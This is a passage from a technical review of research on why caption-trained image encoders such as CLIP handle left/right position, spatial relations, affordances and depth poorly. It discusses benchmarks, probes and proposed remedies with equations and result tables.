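As in the earlier calculation about incentives, adding more captions doesn't change the proportion that mention position, so each training pair still offers the same tiny reward for representing which side the cup is on. Caption wording reduces that reward further, because people who mention position tend to do so after naming everything more noticeable, and by then the caption usually identifies its image anyway. *Why Vision-Language Models Are Shortsighted*, from Mila, the Quebec AI institute, describes a related bias in CLIP-type models, which concentrate on early words and prominent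 objects because short captions dominate training.

Kamath and colleagues conclude that scale alone can't overcome reporting bias, though they acknowledge that such trends may not hold at much larger scales. The OpenCLIP results also concern only the native score, so they can't show what the patch features contain.

Another OpenCLIP model, trained on a mixture that included English translations of foreign captions, scored 27.4%, while the version trained only on English captions scored 30.6%. Kamath and colleagues infer that speakers of all languages omit the same things, which may be true, but two scores this close to chance are poor evidence for it.

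Models that answer in text did much better on the same photographs. LLaVA-1.5 scored 37.6% with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 61.7% with a 13-billion-parameter one. Molmo 7B-D scored 87.6%, and Qwen2-VL, an Alibaba model from 2024, scored 98.3%. People scored 100%.

Kamath and colleagues link these improvements to the greater frequency of spatial language in the models' training text, but the scores don't track that frequency very closely. Both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 use the same image encoder and the same training text, so the 24-point gap between them must come from the later stages, where a larger model clearly helped. Molmo beat both, although spatial phrases are less than half as common in its training text as in LLaVA-1.5's. Its training also included object coordinates, which the phrase count doesn't include. The form of the question matters too. LLaVA-1.5 scored 93.2% on left/right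 pairs when Li and colleagues gave it each caption separately, whereas this test listed all four captions at once.

Qwen2-VL's score is even harder to interpret, because its developers haven't disclosed all of its training data, so we don't know whether captions taught it these relations. The same is true of GPT-4o (91.5%) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (98.5%). Such scores can't show whether enough captions would eventually suffice. Qwen2-VL's score does show that an image encoder joined to a language model can learn these four relations from some kind of training data.

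### What people write when somebody asks

Captions might omit position and time because words convey them badly, or because people don't bother to mention them. To separate these explanations, Kamath and colleagues had crowd workers caption the same 100 random COCO images under four different sets of instructions. COCO's original instructions don't specifically call for position or number. Those for LLaVA-1.5 and for PixMo, the source of Molmo's captions, call for both. The researchers' own instructions call for position, number, time and negation (what is not there or not the case). The researchers then checked the captions by hand.

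| Captions that mention | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | Kamath and colleagues' own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | 8% | 17% | 21% | 14% |
| Time | 2% | 0% | 1% | 44% |
| Number | 23% | 38% | 43% | 39% |
| Negation | 2% | 3% | 12% | 52% |

Time is the clearest case. At most 2 captions in 100 mentioned it under the existing instructions, and 44 did when the instructions asked for it, so words can express such facts. Mentions of position rose less. PixMo's request raised them from 8 to 21, but the researchers' own request raised them only to 14, which could be chance in samples of this size. Perhaps workers who had four things to cover and were still trying to be brief gave position less room.

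Longer captions only partly replace asking people for specific details. When the researchers used COCO's instructions but raised the minimum length from 8 words to 50, 10 of 50 captions included a spatial relation, more than double the earlier rate. None mentioned time, but COCO's instructions discourage that, so we can learn little from this.

So people seem to leave these facts out of captions mostly by habit. Grice thought that people learn to follow the maxims in childhood and that departing from them takes effort, which people evidently make when asked for something specific. The evidence about physical causality is less direct, because workers who wrote "before" or "after" had to place a scene in time, which is easier than predicting what would happen if somebody pushed the cup.

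Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to collect enough such captions to train a model and test whether it would learn from them, so they ran a small experiment on counting instead. They further trained LLaVA-1.5 13B on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share as in the captions annotators wrote under their instructions. The model's score on a counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training on the same number of ordinary LLaVA-1.5 examples, 6.9% of which involved counting, raised it only to 50.7%.

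That 3.7-point difference amounts to about 19 of the test's 507 pictures. The extra training examples were counting questions from an existing dataset, not captions. The experiment therefore shows that a model can improve at a neglected skill when it trains on more examples of that skill, but it doesn't show that rewritten captions would have the same effect.

In a 2023 study, Kamath and colleagues trained CLIP further on 4 million LAION captions that contained spatial prepositions, but its score on spatial relations in their photographs of household objects rose only from 31.0% to 33.1%. They then added a copy of each caption with the preposition reversed. CLIP learned to narrow the options to the two versions, but it couldn't learn which was right, even on its training data. Part of the reason may be that web captions follow no convention about whether "left" means the viewer's left or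 the subject's.

Other results are more favorable to captions. Two OpenCLIP models averaged 52% when choosing between captions with "behind", barely above the 50% expected from guessing, but 67% when the captions used "in the background", a much more common expression. Weng and colleagues built pairs of correct and reversed captions from 4,891 "why" questions, and training on them raised NegCLIP's score on their causal test from 50.9% to 61.5%. Google DeepMind's *TIPS* (2024) reports that replacing noisy web captions with synthetic descriptions significantly improved an image encoder on dense tasks, which require a prediction for every part of the image. Better captions can therefore change the encoder itself, though adding more prepositions isn't enough to make captions better.

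### Where could you sit?

Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) suspect in *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* that no caption can convey certain knowledge of scenes. They studied affordances, the actions a scene makes possible for a person. These involve both spatial layout and physical causality. For example, a person can sit on something only if they can get to it and it will hold their weight.

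The researchers collected descriptions of 40 unpublished photographs from 2,043 people and 18 vision-language models, the newest from 2025. The 15 tasks covered general knowledge, affordances, sensations, emotions and the future of the scene. The three affordance tasks were to list what one might do in the scene, tell a blind person how to walk through it, and describe where one could sit.

Many of these tasks have no single right answer, so the researchers measured how closely the models' descriptions resembled people's:

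$$\text{score}=\frac{d-d_{\text{same}}}{d_{\text{other}}-d_{\text{same}}}$$

A separate network turns every description into a vector. The median distance between the model's descriptions and people's descriptions of the same picture is d. The lower anchor, d_same, is the distance between one person's description and the average of everyone else's. The upper anchor, d_other, is a value near the top of the range of distances between people's descriptions of different pictures. A score of 0 means that the model's descriptions are as close to people's as people's are to one another's, and a score of 1 means that they are as far from people's as if they described another picture.

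Scores on affordance tasks were about 0.18 worse than the average of the other four groups. Rewording the prompts helped with sensations, emotions and predictions but made no detectable difference to affordances. Rosenberg and colleagues also report no significant improvement in newer models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the estimated trend was towards improvement and its confidence interval only just included zero.

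The score measures resemblance, so a model could lose points for recommending a perfectly good chair that nobody else had mentioned. But a test with right and wrong answers also shows a large gap between models and people. *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (2025) tested 17 models on 2,000 questions. Gemini 2.0 Pro, one of the best, got 18% exactly right, while people got between 81% and 85%.

To test whether the models were failing to see the layout, Rosenberg and colleagues replaced the photographs with text that described it explicitly. The text for a church described chairs directly in front of the reader and the altar about 25 metres away, up two shallow stairs. Six models did the walking and sitting tasks from the text alone. Their average score got worse, from 0.16 with photographs to 0.22 with text. People given the same text scored 0.11.

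Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the encoder wasn't the cause. The result does point to the language model, which was given the layout in words and still answered less like a person, but it doesn't rule out additional faults in the encoder. The gaps are also modest. With photographs, the six models came almost as close to people's usual answers as people did with only the text. Telling the models "You are standing where the camera is, facing into the scene" also helped slightly, mainly with sitting.

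The researchers then compared two collections of 12 million captions each with instructional articles from the website WikiHow. Words about possible actions were only slightly rarer in the captions than equally common words about feelings. Phrases such as "path through the forest" were, if anything, more frequent in the captions than in WikiHow. The big difference was that the captions used the word "you" much less, because they hardly ever address somebody who might act in the scene. Some of this is a difference of genre, since WikiHow's purpose is to give instructions.

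Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that understanding affordances may require three-dimensional experience of a kind that "no photograph and no caption can fully encode". Their own data count against the part about captions. When they asked people what one could do in a scene, including how to walk through it and where to sit, they received about 1,200 written answers for the 40 photographs. People who had read only the text gave answers about sitting that were nearly indistinguishable from those of people who had seen the picture (a score of 0.04). A caption can evidently convey this information to a reader who already has long experience of sitting on chairs. The study trained no models, so it doesn't show whether captions could teach this information to one.

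The failure of 18 existing models doesn't answer that question either, because it may only mean that their training text rarely stated where a person could sit. Kamath and colleagues raised mentions of time from almost none to 44% by changing the instructions, and asking people to say where a visitor could sit, and why, ought to work just as well. The part about photographs is also doubtful, because *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) found cues to affordances in the features of existing image models. The models that were best at marking the usable regions of objects also organised their features by object part.

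But an instruction can only elicit what people can put into words, which may exclude some of what a body learns about balance and reach. There is also little evidence so far that models learn from better captions. They have gained a few points on a counting test, made some progress with causal phrases, and made almost none with prepositions. A fair test of the embodiment claim would compare a model trained on millions of captions that tell the reader what they could do in each scene with a model that had learned by moving through three-dimensional spaces.

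## Left and right in caption-trained image encoders

Testing whether a model can tell left from right requires pictures with no other clues to the answer. Kamath and colleagues created a dataset of such pictures, What's Up, in 2023. Using a camera on a tripod, they took 205 sets of four photographs, moving the objects between shots and changing almost nothing else. In half of the sets, a small object is on, under, left of or right of a table, chair or armchair. These sets contain 412 photographs (the paper's own count is 408). In the other half, two objects of similar size stand on a black tabletop, one of them in front of, behind, left of or right of the other. Most photographs of dogs and tables show the dog underneath, so the researchers also photographed a dog on a table.

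As in the earlier OpenCLIP test, a model chooses from four captions that differ only in the preposition. Two of OpenAI's CLIP models chose correctly for 31.0% and 26.1% of the photographs, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The best of the 18 models tested, a version of the image-text model BLIP with extra training on questions about pictures, got 47.8%. Some models chose the same one or two prepositions for every photograph.

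Kamath and colleagues also examined CLIP's pooled embeddings directly. If these stored "on" and "under" in the same way for every object, the vector for a mug on a table, minus the vector for a mug under a table, plus the vector for a bowl under a table, should land nearest to the vector for a bowl on a table. This worked in 9% of cases, averaged over four CLIP models. The same arithmetic with colours (red mug − yellow mug + yellow bowl) worked in 61%. The 9% is below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because one of the wrong candidates, the bowl under the table, is itself part of the sum. The colour test has the same problem, so the gap suggests that CLIP stores position less consistently than colour.

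These scores don't show whether the pooled embedding lacks the side or contains it in a form that the captions' vectors don't pick up.

### Does one vector have room for objects and places?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no amount of training could solve the problem. They claim to prove that if a model gives each image and each text a single vector of length 1 and compares the vectors by cosine similarity, it can't correctly represent both what is in a picture and how those things are arranged. They make similar claims about attributes, such as which of two objects is red, and about negation. The proof assumes encoders that can place any picture or caption anywhere in the space, so any contradiction would have to come from the geometry of the space.

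Their conditions are inequalities. For content, a picture of a cup and a plate must match "cup" better than it matches the name of something absent:

$$i(\text{cup, plate})\cdot t(\text{cup})>i(\text{cup, plate})\cdot t(\text{fork})$$

Here i is an image's vector and t is a text's. Two pictures of the same object in different places must also have more similar vectors than pictures of different objects. For spatial relations, different arrangements must have different vectors, and pictures that share a location or relationship must have more similar vectors than pictures that don't.

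The first step of the proof works out where a picture of two objects belongs. Kang and colleagues replace the content inequality with an optimisation problem:

$$v=\underset{\lVert v\rVert=1}{\arg\max}\;\; v\cdot\Big(i_1+i_2-\sum_{j=3}^{M} i_j\Big)$$

The vectors i₁ and i₂ belong to pictures of the cup alone and the plate alone, and the rest belong to other objects. The bracket equals 2(i₁ + i₂) minus the sum of all M objects' vectors. The derivation assumes that this last sum is about zero, because random directions in a high-dimensional space should cancel out. The best v then points along i₁ + i₂, so the picture's vector must be the sum of its objects' vectors, rescaled to length 1.

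Spatial detail has to fit around this sum. Since pictures of the same objects must stay close together, each arrangement gets the sum, slightly shrunk, plus a small component e of fixed length at right angles to it. The contradiction needs three pictures, and the cup and plate can illustrate it. In picture 1, both are in the left half of the frame and the cup is left of the plate. In picture 2, they have swapped places. In picture 3, the cup is left of the plate again but both are in the right half. Let t₁ and t₂ be the captions that put the cup and the plate on the left of the frame, and t₃ "cup left of plate". Optimising again, each e points towards the captions that are true of its picture and away from the false ones:

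$$e_1\propto t_1+t_2+t_3,\qquad e_2\propto t_1+t_2-t_3,\qquad e_3\propto -t_1-t_2+t_3$$

So e₃ is −e₂. But picture 1 shares its location with picture 2 and its order with picture 3, so e₁ should have a positive inner product with both e₂ and e₃. Two opposite vectors can't both have a positive inner product with e₁, and giving the captions different weights doesn't change this.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the inequalities to the optimisation problems. The content condition requires only that "cup" and "plate" score higher than "fork", so a vector that gives the cup three times as much weight as the plate also satisfies it, as do many others. The cancellation is also doubtful, because a sum of M random unit vectors typically has length √M, about 32 for a thousand objects, while 2(i₁ + i₂) has length about 2.8. The sum vanishes if the objects' vectors are spaced perfectly evenly,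 but the conditions don't require that.

Without the optimisation, the three pictures are easy to accommodate. Give each of them the same object coordinates plus three small extra ones. The first is 1 because the objects are side by side. The second is 1 for the left half of the frame and −1 for the right half. The third is 1 if the cup is left of the plate and −1 if it is on the right. The spatial components are then

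$$e_1=(1,1,1),\qquad e_2=(1,1,-1),\qquad e_3=(1,-1,1)$$

and both e₁·e₂ and e₁·e₃ equal 1. The caption "a cup to the left of a plate" only needs a positive third coordinate for cosine similarity to favour pictures 1 and 3. Nothing in the inequalities rules this out. Covering many kinds of object would take many more coordinates, and perhaps training would never find such an arrangement, but the proof was supposed to hold even for a small set of objects and ideal encoders.

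The result is better read as describing what happens if the vector for a picture of several objects is the sum of vectors for the individual objects. CLIP's image vectors look somewhat like such sums. Kang and colleagues found that the more objects a COCO photograph contains, the less its vector resembles the vector for any one object's label. Beyond six to eight objects, the similarity is about as low as for random noise.

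Even if the proof had no gaps, it would cover only single vectors compared by cosine similarity. Kang and colleagues' own remedy instead uses patch features and a different way of scoring. They compute a grid of similarities between every word token and every image patch, then replace the rows for words like "left of" with fixed random patterns. They keep CLIP frozen and train a small convolutional network to score the grid. On What's Up, this raised accuracy from 30.5% to about 63%. Training CLIP further on the same synthetic pictures gave 25.5%, and a small network that scored the two pooled vectors gave 25.4%.

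### The part of a vector that the mirror reverses

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, measured what happens to the side in ten public encoders of the CLIP type, including OpenAI's originals and Google's SigLIP 2. Their method relies on mirror images. Flipping a photograph swaps left and right but changes little else, so they split each pooled embedding z into a part that the flip leaves alone and a part that it reverses:

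$$z^{+}=\tfrac12\big(z(\text{photo})+z(\text{mirror})\big),\qquad z^{-}=\tfrac12\big(z(\text{photo})-z(\text{mirror})\big)$$

Suppose the breakfast photograph has the vector (6, 3, 2) and its mirror image has (6, 2, 3). (CLIP would divide both by their length, 7.) Then z⁺ is (6, 2.5, 2.5) and z⁻ is (0, 0.5, −0.5). A probe with weights (0, 1, −1) separates the two images, giving 1 for the photograph and −1 for the mirror image. Suppose also that the caption "a cup to the left of a plate" has the vector (2, 1, 1). Its inner product is 12 + 3 + 2 = 17 with the photograph and 12 + 2 + 3 = 17 with the mirror image, so this caption's score doesn't depend on which side the cup is on, even though the image vector contains that information.

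Likewise, for any weights w, the scores of a photograph and its mirror image differ by exactly 2w·z⁻, so z⁺ does not help tell them apart.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou applied this to the 206 What's Up photographs in which an object is left or right of a piece of furniture. A linear probe on z⁻ identified the side correctly 77% to 99% of the time, depending on the encoder, compared with 65% to 94% for a probe on the whole embedding. Discarding z⁺ improved accuracy for every encoder, presumably because it removed the information about the objects that is unrelated to the side.

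The next test of the native score was whether, for a given caption, it is higher for a photograph than for the photograph's mirror image. Some encoders favour one of the two images whatever the caption is, so the test needs a control. One encoder ranked the original higher 63.1% of the time with the correct caption and 62.1% of the time with the opposite caption, so its preference barely depended on the caption. After correcting for this bias, all ten encoders scored between 47% and 51%, where chance is 50%.

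Mostajabdaveh and Zhou call this an access failure, because the pooled embedding contains the property but the native score can't recover it. This failure closely resembles the earlier calculation, in which every image vector had an extra coordinate for the cup's side and every text vector had a zero there.

In these photographs, the furniture stays in the middle of the frame and only the smaller object moves, so knowing which half of the frame that object is in gives the right answer for 101 of 102 pairs. The exception is a pillow and a chair whose labels are reversed. The probe result therefore shows that the pooled embedding contains the position of the one object that moves, but doesn't show that it records which of two objects is where.

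### A million captions

Perhaps the captions were just badly worded. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tried 22 ways of phrasing left and right, and the best of them scored between 48% and 56% on photographs that they hadn't used to choose it. To see why, they modelled the image vectors for "left" and "right" as two overlapping clouds with the same shape. The accuracy of a pair of captions is then

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2s}\right),\qquad d=\delta\cdot(\mu_{\text{left}}-\mu_{\text{right}})$$

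The vector δ is the difference between the two captions' vectors, and each labelled μ is the centre of the cloud with that label. s is the standard deviation of δ·z among the images in one cloud, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If δ is at right angles to the line between the two centres, d is zero and the accuracy is Φ(0), or 50%. In every encoder, the measured δ was very close to a right angle with this line. The formula predicted the native left/right accuracy to within 1.6 percentage points on average. With the best possible δ, the formula gives an accuracy of 93.5%.

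They next searched a million captions for each encoder, choosing the best pair on half of the objects and testing it on the other half. For nine encoders, the typical result was still between 49% and 56%. The exception was ConvNeXt-CLIP, a convolutional model whose best pair typically scored 68%. One of the winning captions began "somewhat a picture of the the blanket lies on the left-hand side". Nobody would search with that wording, but the caption does help tell left from right. ConvNeXt-CLIP had the most readable left/right information, so its captions needed less alignment with that information to rise above chance.

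A finite search can't prove that no caption would work for the other nine, but this hardly matters in practice because ordinary phrasings fail with all ten.

### Pictures in which only the order changes

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou removed the clue of a single moving object by making 300 sets of pictures in which both objects change places. For each set, they pasted two cut-out objects onto a plain background and rotated the line between them in 90-degree steps, keeping the objects upright, so that object A was to the right of object B, then above, left of and below it. The "left" and "right" pictures have the same two objects in the same two positions and differ only in which object is where.

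Probes on the pooled embedding identified whether the objects were side by side or one above the other with 99.8% to 100% accuracy, but were only 46% to 59% accurate on which object was on which side. Three kinds of nonlinear classifier did little better, although they easily detected artificial signals of the same strength that the researchers had planted in the vectors. A fixed rule applied to the patch features of the same pictures identified all four arrangements with 81% to 99% accuracy, where chance is 25%. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou call this a pooling failure, because the patch features contain the information and the pooled embedding has lost it. The table gives their results for five of the ten encoders.

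| Encoder | What's Up: probe on z⁻ | What's Up: native score | Rotated pairs: probe for which side | Rotated pairs: four arrangements, patch features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 77.1% | 51.0% | 50.7% | 81.9% |
| OpenCLIP (LAION-2B) | 87.8% | 50.0% | 47.0% | 87.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (so400m) | 93.7% | 50.0% | 46.3% | 98.6% |
| ConvNeXt-CLIP | 99.0% | 50.0% | 54.0% | 95.1% |
| RN50-CLIP | 91.3% | 47.1% | 58.7% | 81.1% |
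| Chance | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

This comparison favors the rule for patch features, which receives the names of both objects. The probe receives only the picture's vector and has to decide whether "A" is on the right without being told which object is A. This didn't matter on What's Up, because A was always the smaller thing beside the furniture. But in a rotated pair showing a dog and a suitcase, either could be A. If the choice was arbitrary, no probe of this kind could succeed with new pairs, even if it had the original pixels. The planted signals don't address this problem, because their labels didn't depend on which object was called A.

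The results would be the same whether pooling had lost the order or the probe's input didn't specify which order to detect. A fairer test would give the probe both objects' names, or use the same two objects throughout. Kang and colleagues came closest to this by giving a small network the pooled vectors of both the picture and the caption, and it still scored at chance on What's Up. But they had trained it on synthetic pictures, and it also failed to recover information that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's probes could recover. It is therefore plausible but not established that pooling loses the order, and the patch-feature result holds either way.

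The same doubt applies to cluttered photographs. Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR) pairs ordinary COCO pictures with statements such as "The cat is left of the sofa". On its 1,224 left/right items, probes on the pooled embedding scored between 48% and 53%, about the same as guessing from the text alone. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou kept only the common pairs of objects, the probes scored 48% to 54% and the patch-feature rule scored 72% to 75%. Here too, only the rule received the objects' names. The rule scored lower than it did on What's Up, which suggests that clutter makes the task harder even for patch features.

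### A repair that needs no training

The rule itself is simple. Each patch j has a horizontal coordinate x_j, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and a feature p_j. The system multiplies each feature by its coordinate and averages over the N patches. Leaving out a rescaling step,

$$X=\frac1N\sum_{j} x_j\,p_j,\qquad \text{score}(A\text{ left of }B)=X\cdot\big(t(B)-t(A)\big)$$

Suppose a row has three patches at positions −1, 0 and 1, with similarities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 to "cup" and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 to "plate". The average of position times similarity is (−0.3 + 0 + 0.1)/3, or about −0.07, for the cup and about +0.07 for the plate. Subtracting the cup's average from the plate's gives about 0.13, which is positive, so the cup is on the left. For "right of", the program swaps the two names.

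Accuracy depends heavily on how patch features are converted for comparison with text vectors, since the two aren't directly comparable. Passing each patch separately through CLIP's last layers doesn't solve this. With CLIP ViT-B/16, that method scored 13% on left and right in What's Up, much worse than guessing. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou instead calculated each patch's contribution to the pooled embedding and used those contributions as the features, which scored 77%.

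They tested the repair on a search problem with 118,287 COCO photographs. For each query, they compared the correct photograph with others that contain the same two kinds of object in the reverse order. The native score was higher for the correct photograph 51% to 53% of the time, and the repaired score 81% to 96%. When the comparison included 20 reversed photographs at once, the correct one ranked first in about 5% of searches before the repair, as expected from chance, and in 37% to 75% afterwards.

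The repaired system still needs someone to supply the two objects and the relation. A simple program that extracts them from ordinary sentences succeeded on only 37% of left/right queries, which reduced average accuracy from 87% to 63%. Ordinary caption searches became slightly less accurate.

The encoder learned from captions what cups and plates look like, and its patch features preserve roughly where they are. The researchers wrote a line of code that defines "left", so the encoder never has to interpret the word.

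### Can CLIP learn the word from better captions?

An alternative is to train CLIP on captions that mention left and right, but the results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on whether this works.

Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained a tiny CLIP on artificial data. Each image was a row of ten pixels, each empty or filled by one of about twenty numbered objects. A typical caption was "17 is on the left of 19". They kept five objects out of the two-object training images, then tested the model on pairs of those five. An answer counted as correct only if the right caption had a higher cosine similarity to the image than every other caption, including the one with the objects reversed.

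The model learned to do this. A version with one layer in each encoder matched 82% of the new pairs correctly with 20 kinds of object and 89% with 25. With images of four by four pixels, the figure was 98%. Adding kinds of object improved accuracy a lot, but showing each pair in more positions made little difference.

Yamamoto and colleagues also worked out how the image encoder distinguishes left from right. The encoder builds its summary vector by giving more weight, or attention, to some pixels than to others. The attention an object receives depends partly on what it is and partly on where it is. In models that generalised, the part due to position rose or fell steadily from left to right, so some of the encoder's attention heads gave more attention to the object on the right and others to the one on the left, whatever the objects were. For this to work with unfamiliar objects, the effect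 of position has to outweigh the effect of differences between the objects. When the researchers removed the main source of this slope, accuracy fell from 82% to 55%, and removing two smaller sources as well lowered it to 50%. The model could still recognise which objects were present.

This small model is evidence against Kang and colleagues' claim. It uses one vector per image and compares vectors by cosine similarity, yet it gets both the objects and their order right most of the time. The result doesn't cover all of Kang and colleagues' spatial conditions, but it shows that one vector can represent both content and left/right order.

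Mostajabdaveh and Zhou did not get this result with real photographs. They trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 annotated images, varying the share of captions that state a relation from none to all. On What's Up, the native left/right score averaged 50.0%, with no upward trend, and it made no difference whether the stated relations were true or random. A probe on the pooled embedding improved slightly with true relational captions, so the training had some effect on the image encoder. But the vectors for "left" and "right" captions remained nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.987 when every caption stated a relation. In one condition they separated (0.794), but the native score was still 49.4%.

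One likely reason, which Kamath and colleagues had suggested, is that a batch rarely contains two pictures that match except for a preposition. Such near-duplicates are common in the toy experiment. With 15 objects in the training pairs, ten pictures of each ordered pair and batches of 50, about one two-object picture in five shares its batch with a picture of the same objects in the opposite order. To test this explanation, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou put each photograph's mirror image into the same batch, with "left" and "right" swapped in its caption. Three training runs scored 47%, 49% and 53%. So a shortage of near-duplicates can't be the whole explanation, at least with the 65,536 pictures used in this test.

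The toy setup also uses easier language. In the main experiment every caption uses "left", so the text encoder only has to register which object is named first. When Yamamoto and colleagues used both "left" and "right", a one-layer text encoder failed completely on new pairs, while a two-layer one reached 92%. CLIP's text encoder has many more layers, so a lack of depth is unlikely to have held it back. The pictures probably matter more. A photograph is full of incidental detail that a network can use to memorise which caption goes with which version, whereas a row of ten pixels with two objects contains almost nothing to learn except the objects and their positions.

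The two studies also tested different things. Yamamoto and colleagues used new objects in the same kind of picture, whereas Mostajabdaveh and Zhou used What's Up, which looks quite unlike their training images. Other attempts suggest that this change of scene is a large part of the problem:

- Kamath and colleagues trained CLIP further on 300,000 examples, drawn from relational captions for everyday photographs and ordinary COCO captions. Its accuracy on similar photographs rose by about 15 points, but on What's Up it fell from 31.0% to 26.7%.
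- Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained CLIP further on computer-generated scenes until it fitted them almost perfectly. Its score on What's Up was 48.5%, compared with 50.5% before.
- They also trained small networks to read the side from patch features. With the patches' coordinates included, these scored at least 98% on new pictures of the kind they had trained on, and in 29 of 30 cases no more than 59% on What's Up.

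One modest counterexample is an earlier experiment, cited by Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, in which training on synthetic scenes raised CLIP's left/right accuracy on ordinary photographs from 49% to 56% or 57%.

Models trained like CLIP can evidently learn left and right within one kind of picture, but they seem to have trouble applying what they learn to other kinds. This explanation is less certain for the 24 models trained from scratch, because their scores on What's Up can't show whether they had learned the relation at all. Testing them on unused photographs from their own training collection would show whether they never learned it or learned it but couldn't apply it to the What's Up pictures.

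## Depth and geometry inside encoders trained with and without captions

Patch features can easily preserve which side an object is on, because each one comes from a known place in the grid. Distance from the camera is harder because pixels don't record it directly, so an encoder has to infer it from cues such as perspective, familiar sizes and which object hides part of another. Captions rarely mention it either. Even so, Bolya and colleagues found that one layer of Perception Encoder, which Meta trained to match images and videos with text, gave better depth estimates than any layer of DINOv2, Meta's widely used text-free encoder. That layer was 11 layers before the output, where the estimates were worse than DINOv2's.

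### How researchers measure depth in an encoder

The usual test uses NYUv2, a collection of indoor photographs with distances from a depth sensor. Researchers train a probe, or readout, to predict those distances from the frozen encoder's patch features. *Growing to See* (2026) describes a linear version. At each location, the readout takes the feature h and computes 256 numbers r_k, one for each of 256 distances b_k spaced evenly between 0.001 and 10 metres. The prediction is a weighted average of those distances:

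$$\hat d=\sum_k p_k\,b_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{\max(0,r_k)+0.1}{\sum_j\left[\max(0,r_j)+0.1\right]},\qquad r_k=w_k\cdot h+c_k$$

Suppose there were only three distances, 1, 2 and 3 metres, and the readout computed −1, 0.4 and 1.3 respectively for a patch on the breakfast plate. The weights would be 5%, 25% and 70%, and the predicted distance would be 2.65 metres. The score is the root-mean-square error in metres, so lower is better.

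This readout processes one location at a time, so anything it needs from the rest of the picture must already be in that location's feature. Bolya and colleagues instead used a DPT head, a larger decoder that combines neighbouring locations and can compute some of the geometry itself. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) reports an error of 0.320 metres for one version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, with a DPT head, and 0.559 metres for the same encoder with a linear regression head. Scores from different readouts therefore can't be compared.

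### Perception Encoder, layer by layer

The largest Perception Encoder has 1.9 billion parameters in 50 layers. It learned from 5.4 billion web images with their text, then from 22 million videos with machine-written captions, using a contrastive loss throughout. Image training also included a small loss term that used no text, so captions were not the only supervision. For a sixteenth of each batch, the program hid some patches and trained their features to match those from the intact image.

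Bolya and colleagues froze the encoder and tested its layers separately. They trained the DPT head on NYUv2 to estimate depth, and they trained a standard object detector, Mask R-CNN, to draw boxes around objects in COCO photographs. Tracking needed no trained readout. Given an object's outline in the first frame of a video, the program matched patches in each new frame to the most similar patches in the previous seven frames and copied their labels. The table gives depth errors in metres and tracking scores out of 100, with the best layer's number in brackets.

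| Encoder | Learned from | Depth error, best layer | Depth error, last layer | Tracking, best layer | Tracking, last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-L | Captions | 0.366 (19 of 24) | 0.397 | 39.4 (17) | 37.1 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 0.339 (21 of 27) | 0.369 | 48.7 (16) | 36.3 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | Captions and text-free losses | 0.302 (34 of 40) | 0.324 | 43.5 (32) | 38.8 |
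| DINOv2 (largest) | Images only | 0.279 (27 of 40) | 0.290 | 58.5 (40) | 58.5 |
| Perception Encoder | Captions, small text-free term | 0.249 (39 of 50) | 0.309 | 56.8 (32) | 42.8 |
| Perception Encoder after spatial alignment | The above, plus object outlines | 0.262 (46 of 50) | 0.275 | 61.5 (50) | 61.5 |

Layer 39 of Perception Encoder had the lowest depth error of any layer in the comparison, but its lead over DINOv2 is less certain than it looks. NYUv2 is small and the results were noisy, so Bolya and colleagues kept each model's lowest validation error over 20 passes through the data. Choosing the best layer by the same measure slightly favours a network with more layers. Between layer 39 and the output, the error rises by twice as much as that lead, which is harder to attribute to noise.

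Detection followed the same pattern. The best layer, around layer 40, was about as good as DINOv2's, and the last layer was much worse. With the whole network trained for detection instead of frozen, the original Perception Encoder scored 57.0 on COCO and DINOv2 scored 57.2, so further training can make up for a poor last layer.

Attention patterns may explain why tracking peaks so early. Up to layer 32, each patch attends mostly to its surroundings. From layer 33 on, a few background patches become "global tokens" that all other patches attend to. Bolya and colleagues interpret these later layers as a decoder that gathers information about the whole image. Tracking relies entirely on comparing individual patches, so its performance drops immediately. A depth readout can use some of the whole-image information, which would explain why depth performance peaks several layers later.

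The choice of layer also affects vision-language models. When a language model was attached to layer 47, the average score across text reading, captioning, visual question answering and video was 78.1, compared with 76.9 for layer 41 and 75.9 for the last layer. Bolya and colleagues call the last layer's performance "abysmal" for locating the object that a phrase describes.

### Moving the geometry to the output

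The researchers then trained the encoder further so that its last layer would contain the spatial features, a step they call spatial alignment. One training target is the encoder's own layer 41, frozen as it was before this step. The other comes from SAM 2.1, Meta's segmentation model, which marks out the object at a given point in a picture.

SAM's internal features have global tokens too, so Bolya and colleagues used its output. They queried it with 1,024 points in a 32-by-32 grid. Each location in the picture then had a list of 1,024 numbers, showing how strongly SAM assigned it to the object at each point. Two locations on the cup have similar lists, and a location on the table has a different one. If s_i is the encoder's feature for patch i, t_i is SAM's list for the same patch, and n is the number of patches, the loss is

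$$L_{\text{local}}=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\left[\cos(s_i,s_j)-\cos(t_i,t_j)\right]^2$$

(In practice they also rescaled SAM's similarities.) The loss specifies only which patches should resemble each other, not what an object is or how far away it is.

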